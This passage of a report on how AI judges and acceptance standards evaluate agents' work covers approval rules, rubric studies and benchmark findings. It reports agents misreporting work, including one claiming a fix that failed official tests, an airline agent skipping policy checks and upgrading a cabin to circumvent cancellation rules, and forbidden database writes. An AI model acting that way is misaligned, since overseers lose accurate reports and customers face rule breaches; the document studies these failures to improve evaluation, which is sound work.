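½ × 1 + ½ × 0.94²⁰ ≈ 64.5%

Multiplying average error rates therefore gives only a rough estimate. A team can measure how often the full set of checks wrongly rejects good work by running it on work the team already knows to be good.

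### All, most or a weighted total

A weighted rule gives each criterion a weight wᵢ and approves the work if the weighted share of passed criteria reaches a mark T:

Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≥ T

Here vᵢ is 1 if the judge passes criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. If all criteria must pass, T is 1. A majority rule weights the criteria equally and requires more than half of them to pass.

The table continues the example of 20 criteria with independent 3% errors, assuming that the judge always catches a real fault and that the faulty work violates exactly one criterion.

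| Rule for approval | Good work approved | Faulty work approved |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 pass | 54% | 0% |
| At least 18 of 20 pass | 98% | 89% |
| A majority (11 of 20) passes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 essential criteria all pass, and at least 13 of the other 15 | 85% | 0% if the fault is essential, 80% if it is minor |

A majority rule suits criteria that are rough signs of the same quality, such as how persuasive an essay is. It makes no sense when the work must meet every requirement. If the coupon function passed 19 checks and failed the one on repeat use, it would be approved under a majority rule, and customers could use the same coupon twice.

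Weights don't necessarily prevent this. If the check on repeat use is worth 3 of 40 points and the passing mark is 90%, the function can fail that check and still pass with 92.5%. The last rule in the table addresses the problem by requiring work to pass every essential criterion while allowing some failures on the others. It also leaves fewer criteria on which a single wrong verdict can block good work. Under an all-must-pass rule, one unnecessary criterion can block nearly everything, as the question about recommendations did in the cloud-security experiment.

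Another option is to recheck failures, as MagicSchool did. If a criterion fails only when two independent runs both fail it, the chance of wrongly failing good work on that criterion drops from 3% to 0.09%, and about 98% of good work passes all 20 criteria. However, the second run may also miss a real fault that the first run caught.

Majority voting doesn't correct errors that a model makes consistently, and these can be common. In RuVerBench, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding criteria tested. On these criteria, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, and a majority of nine votes was never correct. A different model may make a better second reviewer. Between pairs of the three leading judges, errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records.

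### RAND's five ways of using a rubric

At the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric to score open-ended work:

- The judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- Another model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- The judge checks each item on a list in a separate call, and a program adds up the passes.
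- A model breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program combines the results with weights.
- Software called DSPy automatically adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

Error is the average distance from experts' scores, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. The checklist was tested on 48 answers to biology questions and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software.

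| Judge | Biology: whole rubric | Biology: item by item | DNA orders: whole rubric | DNA orders: item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

Splitting the list helped the three smaller judges on biology, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it made every judge worse on the DNA orders. Most of the biology differences are within the margin of error.

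Dev and colleagues tried the weighted tree on two sets, and on both it was less accurate than the whole rubric for all five judges. On student essays, GPT-4.1's error was only slightly higher with the tree (13.6%) than with the whole rubric (13.4%), but on a test of whether AI models comply with harmful requests, it rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. The software had chosen the weights using artificial examples, so the larger errors may come from poor weights rather than from splitting the rubric. Rewriting the rubric and adjusting the prompt automatically gave uneven results, with some very large errors.

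RAND recommends judging the whole rubric at once by default and says this reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. But that figure compares newer judges with older or weaker ones that also used the whole rubric, so it mostly measures the difference between models. The evidence for using the whole rubric comes from direct comparisons with judging one criterion at a time. Those comparisons favor the whole rubric overall, but only for models that are old by late 2026.

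The RAND results also concern scores, and none of the five methods required every item to pass, so the experiment can't show which method would make the best approval decisions. A small error may not matter in a score, but an item-by-item total can be close to the experts' score even when the reviewer missed the one failed requirement that should have blocked the work.

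## What "done" means when an agent finishes a task

Two reviewers can apply their criteria correctly and still disagree if they have different ideas of what counts as finished. For an AI agent's work, "done" can refer to at least five standards, each needing different evidence.

| "Done" means | What a reviewer needs to see | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it has finished | The agent's final message | The work may fail when it runs |
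| The tests pass | Results from a test run that actually took place | The tests may cover only part of the request |
| The final state matches the request | The resulting files or database, and a description of the right result | The agent may have skipped a required check |
| The agent broke no rule on the way | The full record of its actions, and the rules | The result may be hard to maintain |
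| A maintainer would merge the result | The change, the project's conventions and a maintainer's judgment | Faults may appear later |

A team's definition of done can combine several of these.

### A case for each gap

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe an agent that reported a fix it hadn't achieved. The agent, built on GPT-5.4, had to make the web framework Django reject any value except True or False in a search option called `isnull`. It added a check that the value is in (True, False) and reported that it had implemented "a minimal fix". But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still passes the check and the project's official test fails. The agent had written a test with the value 1 that would have exposed the mistake, but its test command found no tests to run, and the agent finished anyway.

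Passing a test isn't enough if the test is too narrow. For another Django problem in the same study, a model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the agent's version. But the test covered only part of the required behavior, and the agent's version failed the official tests.

In the tau2-bench benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer by reading and changing a company's database under a written policy, and it can get full credit even if it skips checks the policy requires. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline task in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent canceled both without checking whether the customer had already flown any part of the trip. It also upgraded a cabin to business class to get around the cancellation rules. The benchmark gave full credit because the cancellations were the expected result. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined database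 changes in tasks that an ordinary agent had passed, and found that 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a check that the policy required beforehand.

An agent can also get the right result by permitted means and still write code a maintainer wouldn't merge. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes an agent's attempt at writing a function that cuts text without splitting emoji. The function passed all 26 of the human author's tests, and METR had thrown out runs in which the agent broke its instructions by finding the human solution online. But the agent had written too few tests of its own, its documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards, and its code was longer than necessary. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it mergeable.

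The five standards can't be ranked from least to most strict. Work can fail the tests and still do what the user asked. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request check one specific change and can be too strict for other valid solutions.

### Four ways to score 2,160 conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how much the result depends on who or what does the scoring. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini worked on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench. Each task ran 24 times, which gave 2,160 episodes, an episode being one customer conversation from start to finish. Im scored every episode in four ways:

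- **Final-state score:** The benchmark compares the database and the agent's required actions with an answer key.
- **Judge:** GPT-4.1-mini reads the conversation and the agent's tool calls, then returns pass or fail. It doesn't see the answer key or the policy.
- **Judge with policy:** The same judge also gets the company's full policy.
- **Write rule:** A short program checks whether the task called for a change to the database (a "write") and whether one took place. The episode fails if the two answers differ.

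One customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so although the policy didn't allow it. The episode failed under both the final-state score and the write rule, but the judge passed it after reading a conversation that ended smoothly.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the final-state score on only 56.2%. When they disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed under the final-state score, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that passed.

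By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all episodes. At that pass rate, chance alone would produce 53% agreement with the final-state score, so kappa is only about 0.07. Random verdicts at the same pass rate would also match each other around 90% of the time, so the 98.2% is less impressive than it looks.

Part of the disagreement comes from the standard. A judge that hasn't seen the policy can't know that it forbids a cancellation, so it can only assess whether the agent did what the customer wanted. By that standard, the cancellation succeeded.

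People also give different verdicts when the standard changes. Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the episodes on three questions, without seeing the automatic scores. They judged that the agent handled the request correctly in 68 episodes, followed the policy in 83, and made the right decision about changing the database in 67. Only 55 met all three standards. At least 15 followed the policy without handling the request correctly, so a reviewer who checked only whether the agent followed the policy would disagree on those with one who checked only whether it handled the request correctly, even if neither made a mistake.

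### What the policy text changed

Giving GPT-4.1-mini the policy made it only slightly less lenient as a judge. Im's weighted estimates imply that, of the episodes in which people said the agent had mishandled the request, it passed about 92% without the policy and about 88% with it. Its agreement with people on policy compliance didn't improve. The judge therefore wasn't lenient only because it lacked the policy, and most of its disagreement with the final-state score seems to be ordinary false acceptance.

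Im then ran two stronger judges on the 120 labeled episodes and gave all three judges the full conversations, because the main experiment had shortened long ones. A "forbidden write" in the table is a database change that the task didn't call for and that people judged wrong. Wrong decisions about writes include forbidden writes, missing changes, and changes with the wrong content.

| Scoring method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | All wrong decisions about writes caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
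|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Final-state score | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The policy had a huge effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. With it, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Signal detection theory separates the two possible explanations. If the 55 episodes count as good work and the 53 as faulty work, Sol's d′ is about 1.2 with or without the policy, while c rises from about −0.2 to 1.2. The policy made Sol much stricter and no better at telling good work from bad. (Im chose the sample partly to include disagreements, so these rates wouldn't hold for all 2,160 episodes.)

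Some of those 40 rejections may not be mistakes, though. At first, the two people agreed on policy compliance for only 65% of episodes. They then decided to judge only whether the final state complied with the policy, and to forgive missteps that the agent had corrected. Their agreement rose to 74%, though kappa stayed at about 0.3. A judge with the full policy and conversation could reasonably fail an agent for skipping a check that the people had agreed to overlook. Im doesn't report what Sol objected to, so it's unclear how many of the rejections this explains.

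The write rule's perfect record on forbidden writes is weaker evidence than it seems. Im counted a write as forbidden only if the task didn't call for one, and the rule fails every such write, so it couldn't have missed any. The 24 of 53 is a fairer figure. Most of the errors the rule missed were writes that the task called for but with the wrong content or timing. The rule also needs someone to specify beforehand whether each task calls for a write. Even so, it makes no model calls, and none of the judges matched the human labels significantly better than it did on either the request or the write decision.

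### A reviewer without the right evidence

Im also tried having a reviewer check agents' writes to the database. Without one, agents made forbidden writes in 11.1% of episodes (19.3% in airline tasks and 0.8% in retail). In the strictest setup, GPT-4.1-mini read the policy and a digest of the conversation before each write, and could block the write if the agent failed to address its objections. Forbidden writes didn't fall significantly.

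In one retail case, the reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly objecting that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The database had returned that status to the agent, but it appeared at character 950 of the output, and the reviewer's digest kept only the first 800 characters. Rewording the standard wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer never saw the order's status.

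### When the answer key is one reading of the policy

The final-state score is also open to dispute, because whoever wrote the answer key had to interpret the policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depend on policy passages with more than one defensible reading.

One passage in the policy says that agents may offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents took this to mean that the customer must change or cancel first, so they withheld the compensation. Under the answer key, the correct action was to grant it, and agents got credit once in 24 runs of two such tasks. An agent that reads the sentence literally scores zero, as does one that ignores the policy.

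Researchers disagree about this rule too. Cao treats the answer key's reading as one of several valid ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) examined an earlier version of the airline tasks and classed answer keys as policy violations if they awarded compensation without a change or cancellation.

The policy also doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a basic-economy ticket and then use the new cabin class to change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed this in one task and refused it in another, without changing the policy. A judge that applied either reading consistently would disagree with one of the two answer keys.

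### Reviewers that quote a pass and report a failure

Guo and colleagues kept the standard for coding agents fixed and varied the evidence. A patch (a proposed code change) counted as correct if it passed the project's official tests. The main set contained 154 attempts by an agent built on GPT-5.4, of which 101 were faulty, mostly because the agent had left something out. Six reviewers could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", and each decision was the majority of five votes.

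The reviewers saw three kinds of evidence. The first was the agent's own material, such as the patch or the full record of its work. The second was a set of organized but unchecked notes on the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions. The third was the official test results, with or without the warnings from the notes.

The patch alone did not show what the agent had left out. In a smaller set used to design the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions. The table compares the notes with the test results on the other 122 attempts.

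| Reviewer | Faulty patches rejected: notes → test results | Correct patches rejected: notes → test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

With the notes, the reviewers that caught more faulty patches generally rejected more correct ones too. With the test results, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer correct ones. But the same tests decided which patches counted as correct, so these reviewers had been given the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore present these results as an upper limit.

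That makes the remaining errors more surprising. In their prompt, the researchers called the official results "the decisive signal". They told reviewers to reject a patch if the relevant tests failed, and to accept it if the tests passed and no concrete obstacle was visible. They also warned them not to reject a patch merely because it was large or edited tests.

On a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama still rejected 10. Each time, it gave failed tests as its reason, although the evidence it cited showed that the tests had passed. It rejected one correct patch to a PHP program in all five of its votes. The bug report described the original fault in detail, and Llama apparently mistook that description for the test result.

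Qwen 2.5 72B had the same problem more often, and the instructions didn't fix it. In a rerun without the explicit rules, it rejected 41 of 53 correct patches when the unchecked warnings were absent and 28 when they were present. With the rules in the prompt, it rejected 40 without the warnings and 45 with them. The researchers examined 198 of its wrongful rejections and found that 173 contradicted the evidence Qwen had cited. These are small or older models, and GPT-4.1 made no such errors. But when a test result is enough to decide whether a patch is correct, a team can avoid the risk by having ordinary code read the result.

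Teams rarely have official tests for new work, so Guo and colleagues also built a review process that doesn't use them. It rejects empty patches and patches that introduce certain coding errors. A model then writes a test, which counts only if it fails on the original code, and Llama decides the remaining cases. On 121 attempts, the process rejected 76% of the faulty patches but also 66% of the correct ones.

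Passing a generated test was weak evidence that a patch worked. Of the patches accepted for passing one, only 30% were correct, compared with 26% of all patches in the set. Failing a test was slightly stronger evidence that a patch was faulty. Of the patches rejected for failing one, 82% were faulty, compared with 74% of the whole set.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

In March, METR (2026) published a study comparing passing tests with the last standard in the table, whether a maintainer would merge the change. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that scores patches with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems, without being told which patches came from AI. They knew the patches had passed the tests and could accept each one or request changes.

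The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. This is roughly the human equivalent of an AI reviewer giving different verdicts on the same work, though the original reviewers may have been different people and project standards can change. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

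After this adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Some of the maintainers' objections were about style or project conventions. Others were that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which means the tests had missed a functional fault.

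METR had found a similar gap in August 2025, with 18 tasks and an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human authors' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and considered none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the human authors' tests, and none of those four included adequate tests of its own. Maintainers in the later study were told to ignore missing tests, so part of the difference between the two results comes from another change of standard.

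People made the merge decisions in both studies, so the results show a gap between two standards but don't measure how sensitive an AI judge is to wording. An AI judge that approved every patch with passing tests would be right if the standard were passing tests, but wrong about half the time if the standard were whether people would merge the patch. The gap may also have changed, since the newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents could not respond to feedback.

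A maintainer's decision can also depend on things outside the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people with code-review experience. Their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on its scope, the reasons given for it and checks beyond the automated ones. They also wanted a contributor who answers questions and someone responsible for the code after the merge. A judge that reads only the patch has no evidence about the last two conditions.

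Even merged work may not be finished. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from coding agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the people's, and about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that wrote the original.

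## Settling the standard before review

A team can avoid many disputes about whether work is "done" by defining the word before the review starts. Otherwise, the reviewer picks a definition during the review and may pick a different one next time.

An acceptance standard needs to state the exact requirement, the threshold for rejection, any exceptions, what is out of scope, what evidence the reviewer must see, and what to decide when that evidence is missing. Most of these match the six dimensions on which Weng and colleagues compared safety policies. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, usefully requires each criterion to be clear and measurable, to test only one thing, and to be independent of the others. If the standard uses a scale, the levels need descriptions too. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a project on AI tutoring, describes observable behavior for the scores 5, 3 and 1 and specifies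 how to combine them.

### Rewriting the coupon standard

The original requirement for the coupon function was "Reduce the order total by the coupon's percentage. Refuse expired coupons." Suppose the shop owner goes through the six parts in order.

The requirement leaves open whether a coupon works on its expiry date, whether it works twice, and how to round the total. The owner decides that a coupon works through the end of its expiry date and once per order, and that totals round to the nearest cent. These are business decisions that neither the programmer nor the judge should have to make.

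The owner then sets the threshold. Any failed requirement blocks the merge, while remarks on style or speed are only recorded as comments. The owner adds an exception that allows two different coupons to be combined, because a judge could read "once per order" as a ban on this. Checking that the percentage is between 0 and 100 is out of scope, because the page where staff create coupons already does it.

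The reviewer needs evidence from tests that the shop's own server ran on the submitted code. If the results are missing, the change waits until someone runs the tests. Points that need judgment, however, pass unless the reviewer can quote the fault and explain why it breaks the requirement.

| Part | New text | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement 1 | A valid coupon lowers the total by its percentage, rounded to the nearest cent. | Test |
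| Requirement 2 | A coupon works through the end of its expiry date. After that, the function raises an error and leaves the total unchanged. | Test |
| Requirement 3 | The same coupon works once per order. A second attempt raises an error and leaves the total unchanged. | Test |
| Requirement 4 | The error message tells the customer why the coupon didn't work. | Judgment |
| Requirement 5 | The change contains nothing unrelated to coupons. | Judgment |
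| Exception | Two different coupons can apply to the same order. | Test |
| Out of scope | The range of the percentage, style and speed. | No check |
| Threshold | Reject the change if it fails any requirement. | Ordinary code |
| Evidence | Test results from the shop's server, for the submitted version. | Ordinary code |
| Default | Without test results, wait. On requirements 4 and 5, pass unless the reviewer can quote a fault and explain it. | Ordinary code for the tests, the judge for the rest |

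The test for requirement 3 could look like this:

```python
def test_same_coupon_works_once():
    order = Order(total=Decimal("100.00"))
    coupon = Coupon("SAVE20", percent=20, expires=date(2026, 12, 31))
    today = date(2026, 12, 5)

    apply_coupon(order, coupon, today)
    assert order.total == Decimal("80.00")

    with pytest.raises(CouponAlreadyUsed):
        apply_coupon(order, coupon, today)
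    assert order.total == Decimal("80.00")
```

With these requirements and this test, judges no longer have to decide whether the function "works". The original function fails the test because the second call lowers the total to $64 instead of raising an error. It also fails requirement 1, since 15% off a $9.99 order gives $8.4915.

A test can confirm that an error message exists, but someone still has to judge whether a customer would understand it. Requirement 5 also needs judgment, because a change to a shared file may or may not relate to coupons. The rules on evidence and defaults apply to every change, so the team can move them to its definition of done. The rest are acceptance criteria for this item.

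### What happens when a team locks the rubric

Tests like this one are *acceptance tests*, programs that check whether the work does what the team asked for. Teams are often advised to write them before the work starts. In their experiment, Guo and colleagues tested how reviewers use test results, not whether writing the tests early helps.

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using a fixed rubric to score qualities that need judgment, such as how well an essay argues. Their system, RULERS, has three stages.

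In the first system, a model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist that describes the score levels and sets rules about evidence. The system stores the checklist with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text. If anyone edits the text, the code changes. The judge then uses the same checklist for every essay.

In the second stage, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the essay. A program checks the citations where it can, then calculates an average for each quality, such as organization:

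μ = (sum of the marks) / (2 × number of items)

Four items with marks of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 4/8 = 0.5, which becomes a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The third stage is *calibration*. A judge may be consistently harsher or more lenient than people, so the researchers adjust the results with a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples.

The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with people's. The measure is a version of kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

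| Material | Raw rubric, one score | Raw rubric + calibration | RULERS | RULERS without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Short texts written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

RULERS as a whole clearly beat the raw rubric on both sets of essays, even after the raw scores received the same calibration. On the summaries, the difference after calibration was 0.03, which is within the margin of error. Locking itself contributed between 0.02 and 0.07 in four comparisons. None of these four differences is convincing alone, but all of them favor locking.

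Hong and colleagues also reordered and paraphrased the source rubrics. RULERS' agreement with people stayed fairly stable, while agreement for methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric tended to shift more. The researchers compared overall agreement, which can hide changes in individual scores. The judges were also old models, and they gave scores rather than approving or rejecting work.

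A locked checklist can be consistently wrong. Hong and colleagues warn that if the original rubric is vague or incomplete, the checklist may preserve the problem. A model also writes the checklist, and if it misreads the rubric, the same mistake will affect every artifact. Someone should read the checklist before the system locks it. The evidence check can catch an invented quotation, but it probably wouldn't catch a reviewer that quotes a passed test and reports a failure, as Llama did in the study by Guo and colleagues.

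Other systems settle more of the decision in advance. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) turns a rubric into a fixed diagram that specifies how to combine the verdicts on separate criteria, so the judge doesn't have to work this out. *ExecRubrics* (2026) converts criteria into code that people can inspect and revise. It also warns that badly written rules can miss valid answers or reward superficial features of a text.

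### Agreeing on the standard before the work starts

In a 2026 post for Anthropic, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a system in which two agents agree on what "done" means before the code for each stage of work is written. A planner agent first expands a short request into a product specification. For each stage, called a sprint, a generator agent proposes what it will build and how to verify it. An evaluator agent reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". The generator then writes the code, and the evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and reports any departures from the contract.

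For a program that lets people make retro video games, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. Rajasekaran says the evaluator's findings were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation.

When a single agent built the game maker, characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system's version was playable, though it cost more than 20 times as much. Rajasekaran is describing a practitioner's experience with one run of each set-up, not a controlled experiment. The three-agent system also added a planner and an evaluator as well as the contracts, so the improvement can't be credited to the contracts.

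The contracts also didn't make the evaluator strict enough. In early runs, it found real problems but then judged them minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions.

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints because the new model could work for longer without them. Rajasekaran also moved the evaluator's check to the end of the run. The evaluator still found gaps by comparing the product with the specification. In a music program, for example, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Agreeing on every stage may therefore become less useful as models improve, but a written description of the result still helps.

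Rajasekaran noticed another effect of wording in a separate web design project, where the generator could read the grading criteria. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed its designs toward a similar look. When the agent doing the work can read the standard, changing the wording can change the work as well as the verdict. Experiments that keep the work fixed can't detect the change in the work.

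### Criteria drift

The main objection to settling a standard early is that people often don't know what they want until they have seen some of the work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They asked nine practitioners to create checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and described each one. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs, and writes checks as code or as prompts for an AI judge.

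Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had a criterion that the extracted names should be proper nouns, and at first failed any output that included something else. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

Two participants interpreted the instruction not to extract hashtags differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" completely, while the other accepted "Nike" as long as the # was gone. EvalGen gave both the same code, which only looked for the # character, so it matched one person's grades but not the other's. Code removes the judge's freedom to interpret a criterion, but it can enforce an interpretation that the user didn't want.

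The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the question of how much of this was a real change of mind and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. With the proper-noun criterion, participants may have realized that their first rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered the standard to fit what the model produced.

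Criteria drift is a good reason to look at examples before writing a standard, but a weaker reason to leave the standard open during review, because the judge would then fill the gaps without telling anyone. One participant suggested that everyone look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria. A team can do this with earlier work or a few trial runs, then write a first version of the standard.

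Shankar and colleagues also tested whether it helps to have people choose the criteria. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool, on 100 product descriptions. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both caught only 33% of the bad summaries, though EvalGen used fewer checks. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which may have helped EvalGen.

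Models can still help find missing criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studied rubrics for legal work, reports that choosing the right criteria from a large pool of suggestions is harder than generating them. That choice matters because an evaluator can't apply a criterion that is missing from its rubric.

### Dated versions and a second look at earlier work

When the team learns something new, it can publish a new numbered, dated version of the standard, with the reason for the change and the artifact that prompted it. Everyone can then tell whether a verdict changed because the standard did. The record also makes it easier to notice when a team keeps lowering its requirements to match what an agent delivers.

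The new version of the standard may change decisions on earlier work. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who update a rubric partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the ones they have already marked. If the new version only adds requirements or raises the threshold, the team needs to re-judge only the work it approved, because no correct rejection can become an approval. If the new version only relaxes the standard, the team needs to re-judge only the work it rejected. The team should also rerun the old version on a sample to measure how often decisions change when the standard stays the same.

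### Work that meets the letter but misses the purpose

Suppose an agent reads the test for repeat use and makes the function keep a list of used coupons on the order object. The test passes because its second call now raises an error. But if the shop loads a fresh copy of the order from its database each time the customer opens the page, and the database doesn't store the list, the customer can reload the page and use the coupon again.

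The agent may not have intended to cheat, since this looks like a reasonable solution to anyone who sees only the test. Hong and colleagues point out that a transparent, standardized evaluator may be easier to exploit once people learn how it scores. They recommend reviewing the rubric regularly, monitoring for unusual results and having people do spot checks.

A team can also hide some tests from the agent that does the work. It can also state the purpose next to the requirement, for example "Customers must not get the same discount twice on one order." The judge can then report that a change meets every criterion but seems to miss the purpose. If this report goes to a person and can't block the change, the judge can't impose new requirements of its own. For the coupon function, the person would publish version 2, with a test that saves the order, loads it again and retries the coupon.

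These measures are advice, and the studies of locked rubrics and criteria drift didn't test them.

### Trying the standard on known cases

Before a team relies on a new standard, it can run the complete review, including the automatic tests and the judge, on work for which people have already settled the right verdict. The set needs good, bad and borderline cases:

| Version of the coupon code | Right verdict | What it can reveal |
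|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | Approve | False rejections |
| Meets every requirement but has awkward variable names | Approve | Whether style affects the verdict |
| Allows repeat use | Reject | A missing or faulty test |
| Refuses a coupon on its expiry date | Reject | An error at the boundary |
| Shows only "Error 42" when it refuses a coupon | Reject | A judge that is too lenient |
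| Shows "This coupon isn't valid for this order" | Unclear | A gap in requirement 4 |

Two people should label the cases separately. If they disagree about the last message, the standard probably needs another sentence about what counts as a reason.

The team then runs every case twice under each of two equivalent wordings, which takes 160 reviews for 40 cases. The team uses the results to calculate the rates of false rejection and false acceptance, the repeat disagreement and the excess flip rate. A person looks at every case with mixed verdicts and decides whether the judge made a mistake or the standard is unclear. After launch, the team can run two wordings on each artifact and send split verdicts to a person. This is a smaller version of the five-wording vote that Subasic and colleagues proposed.

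In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first test whether a judge's measurements stay stable when the prompt varies, then whether they match human assessments.

A small set of known cases can't rule out rare errors. If a judge makes no mistakes on n independent cases, the highest error rate r that remains plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

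(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

With 20 faulty artifacts, r is about 14%, so a judge that rejects all 20 could still approve one in seven faulty artifacts in later reviews. With 300, r is 1%.

Known cases should also resemble the work the judge will review, because *When Rubrics Backfire* found that an edit to a rubric can pass a check on one benchmark and still shift verdicts elsewhere.

Google's guidance on auditing judges covers much of the same ground. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports, it has three parts:

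- Run the judge several times on the same output. Large swings in the scores suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does.
- Use several judges, either with a different criterion for each or with at least two models scoring the same output.

This is advice rather than a new experiment. The first part can miss an ambiguous rubric because a judge may read a vague phrase the same way every time. The third part works best when the models make different mistakes. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, since their agreement adds little new evidence.

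Checks can continue after launch. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a report on a post by Netflix's engineers, describes an AI judge that approves or rejects short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. People regrade about 300 explanations a week, and the team readjusts the judge if its decisions have drifted from the human grades. An AI system can propose changes to the rubric, but a person has to approve them, and the team can quickly return to an earlier version. In case of doubt, the system discards the explanation, which suits Netflix because a false rejection removes only one sentence from a screen.

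Three hundred cases are enough to notice a large change but not a small one. If people normally disagree with the judge on 5% of cases, the weekly figure would vary by chance between about 2.5% and 7.5%. A jump to 10% would stand out, but a rise to 6% wouldn't. Netflix has published no figures on how much the process improved its results.

### When the same standard gets a new judge

Verdicts can also change when a team keeps the standard fixed and replaces the model that reads it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. They had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. Their account of what can change uses a simple formula:

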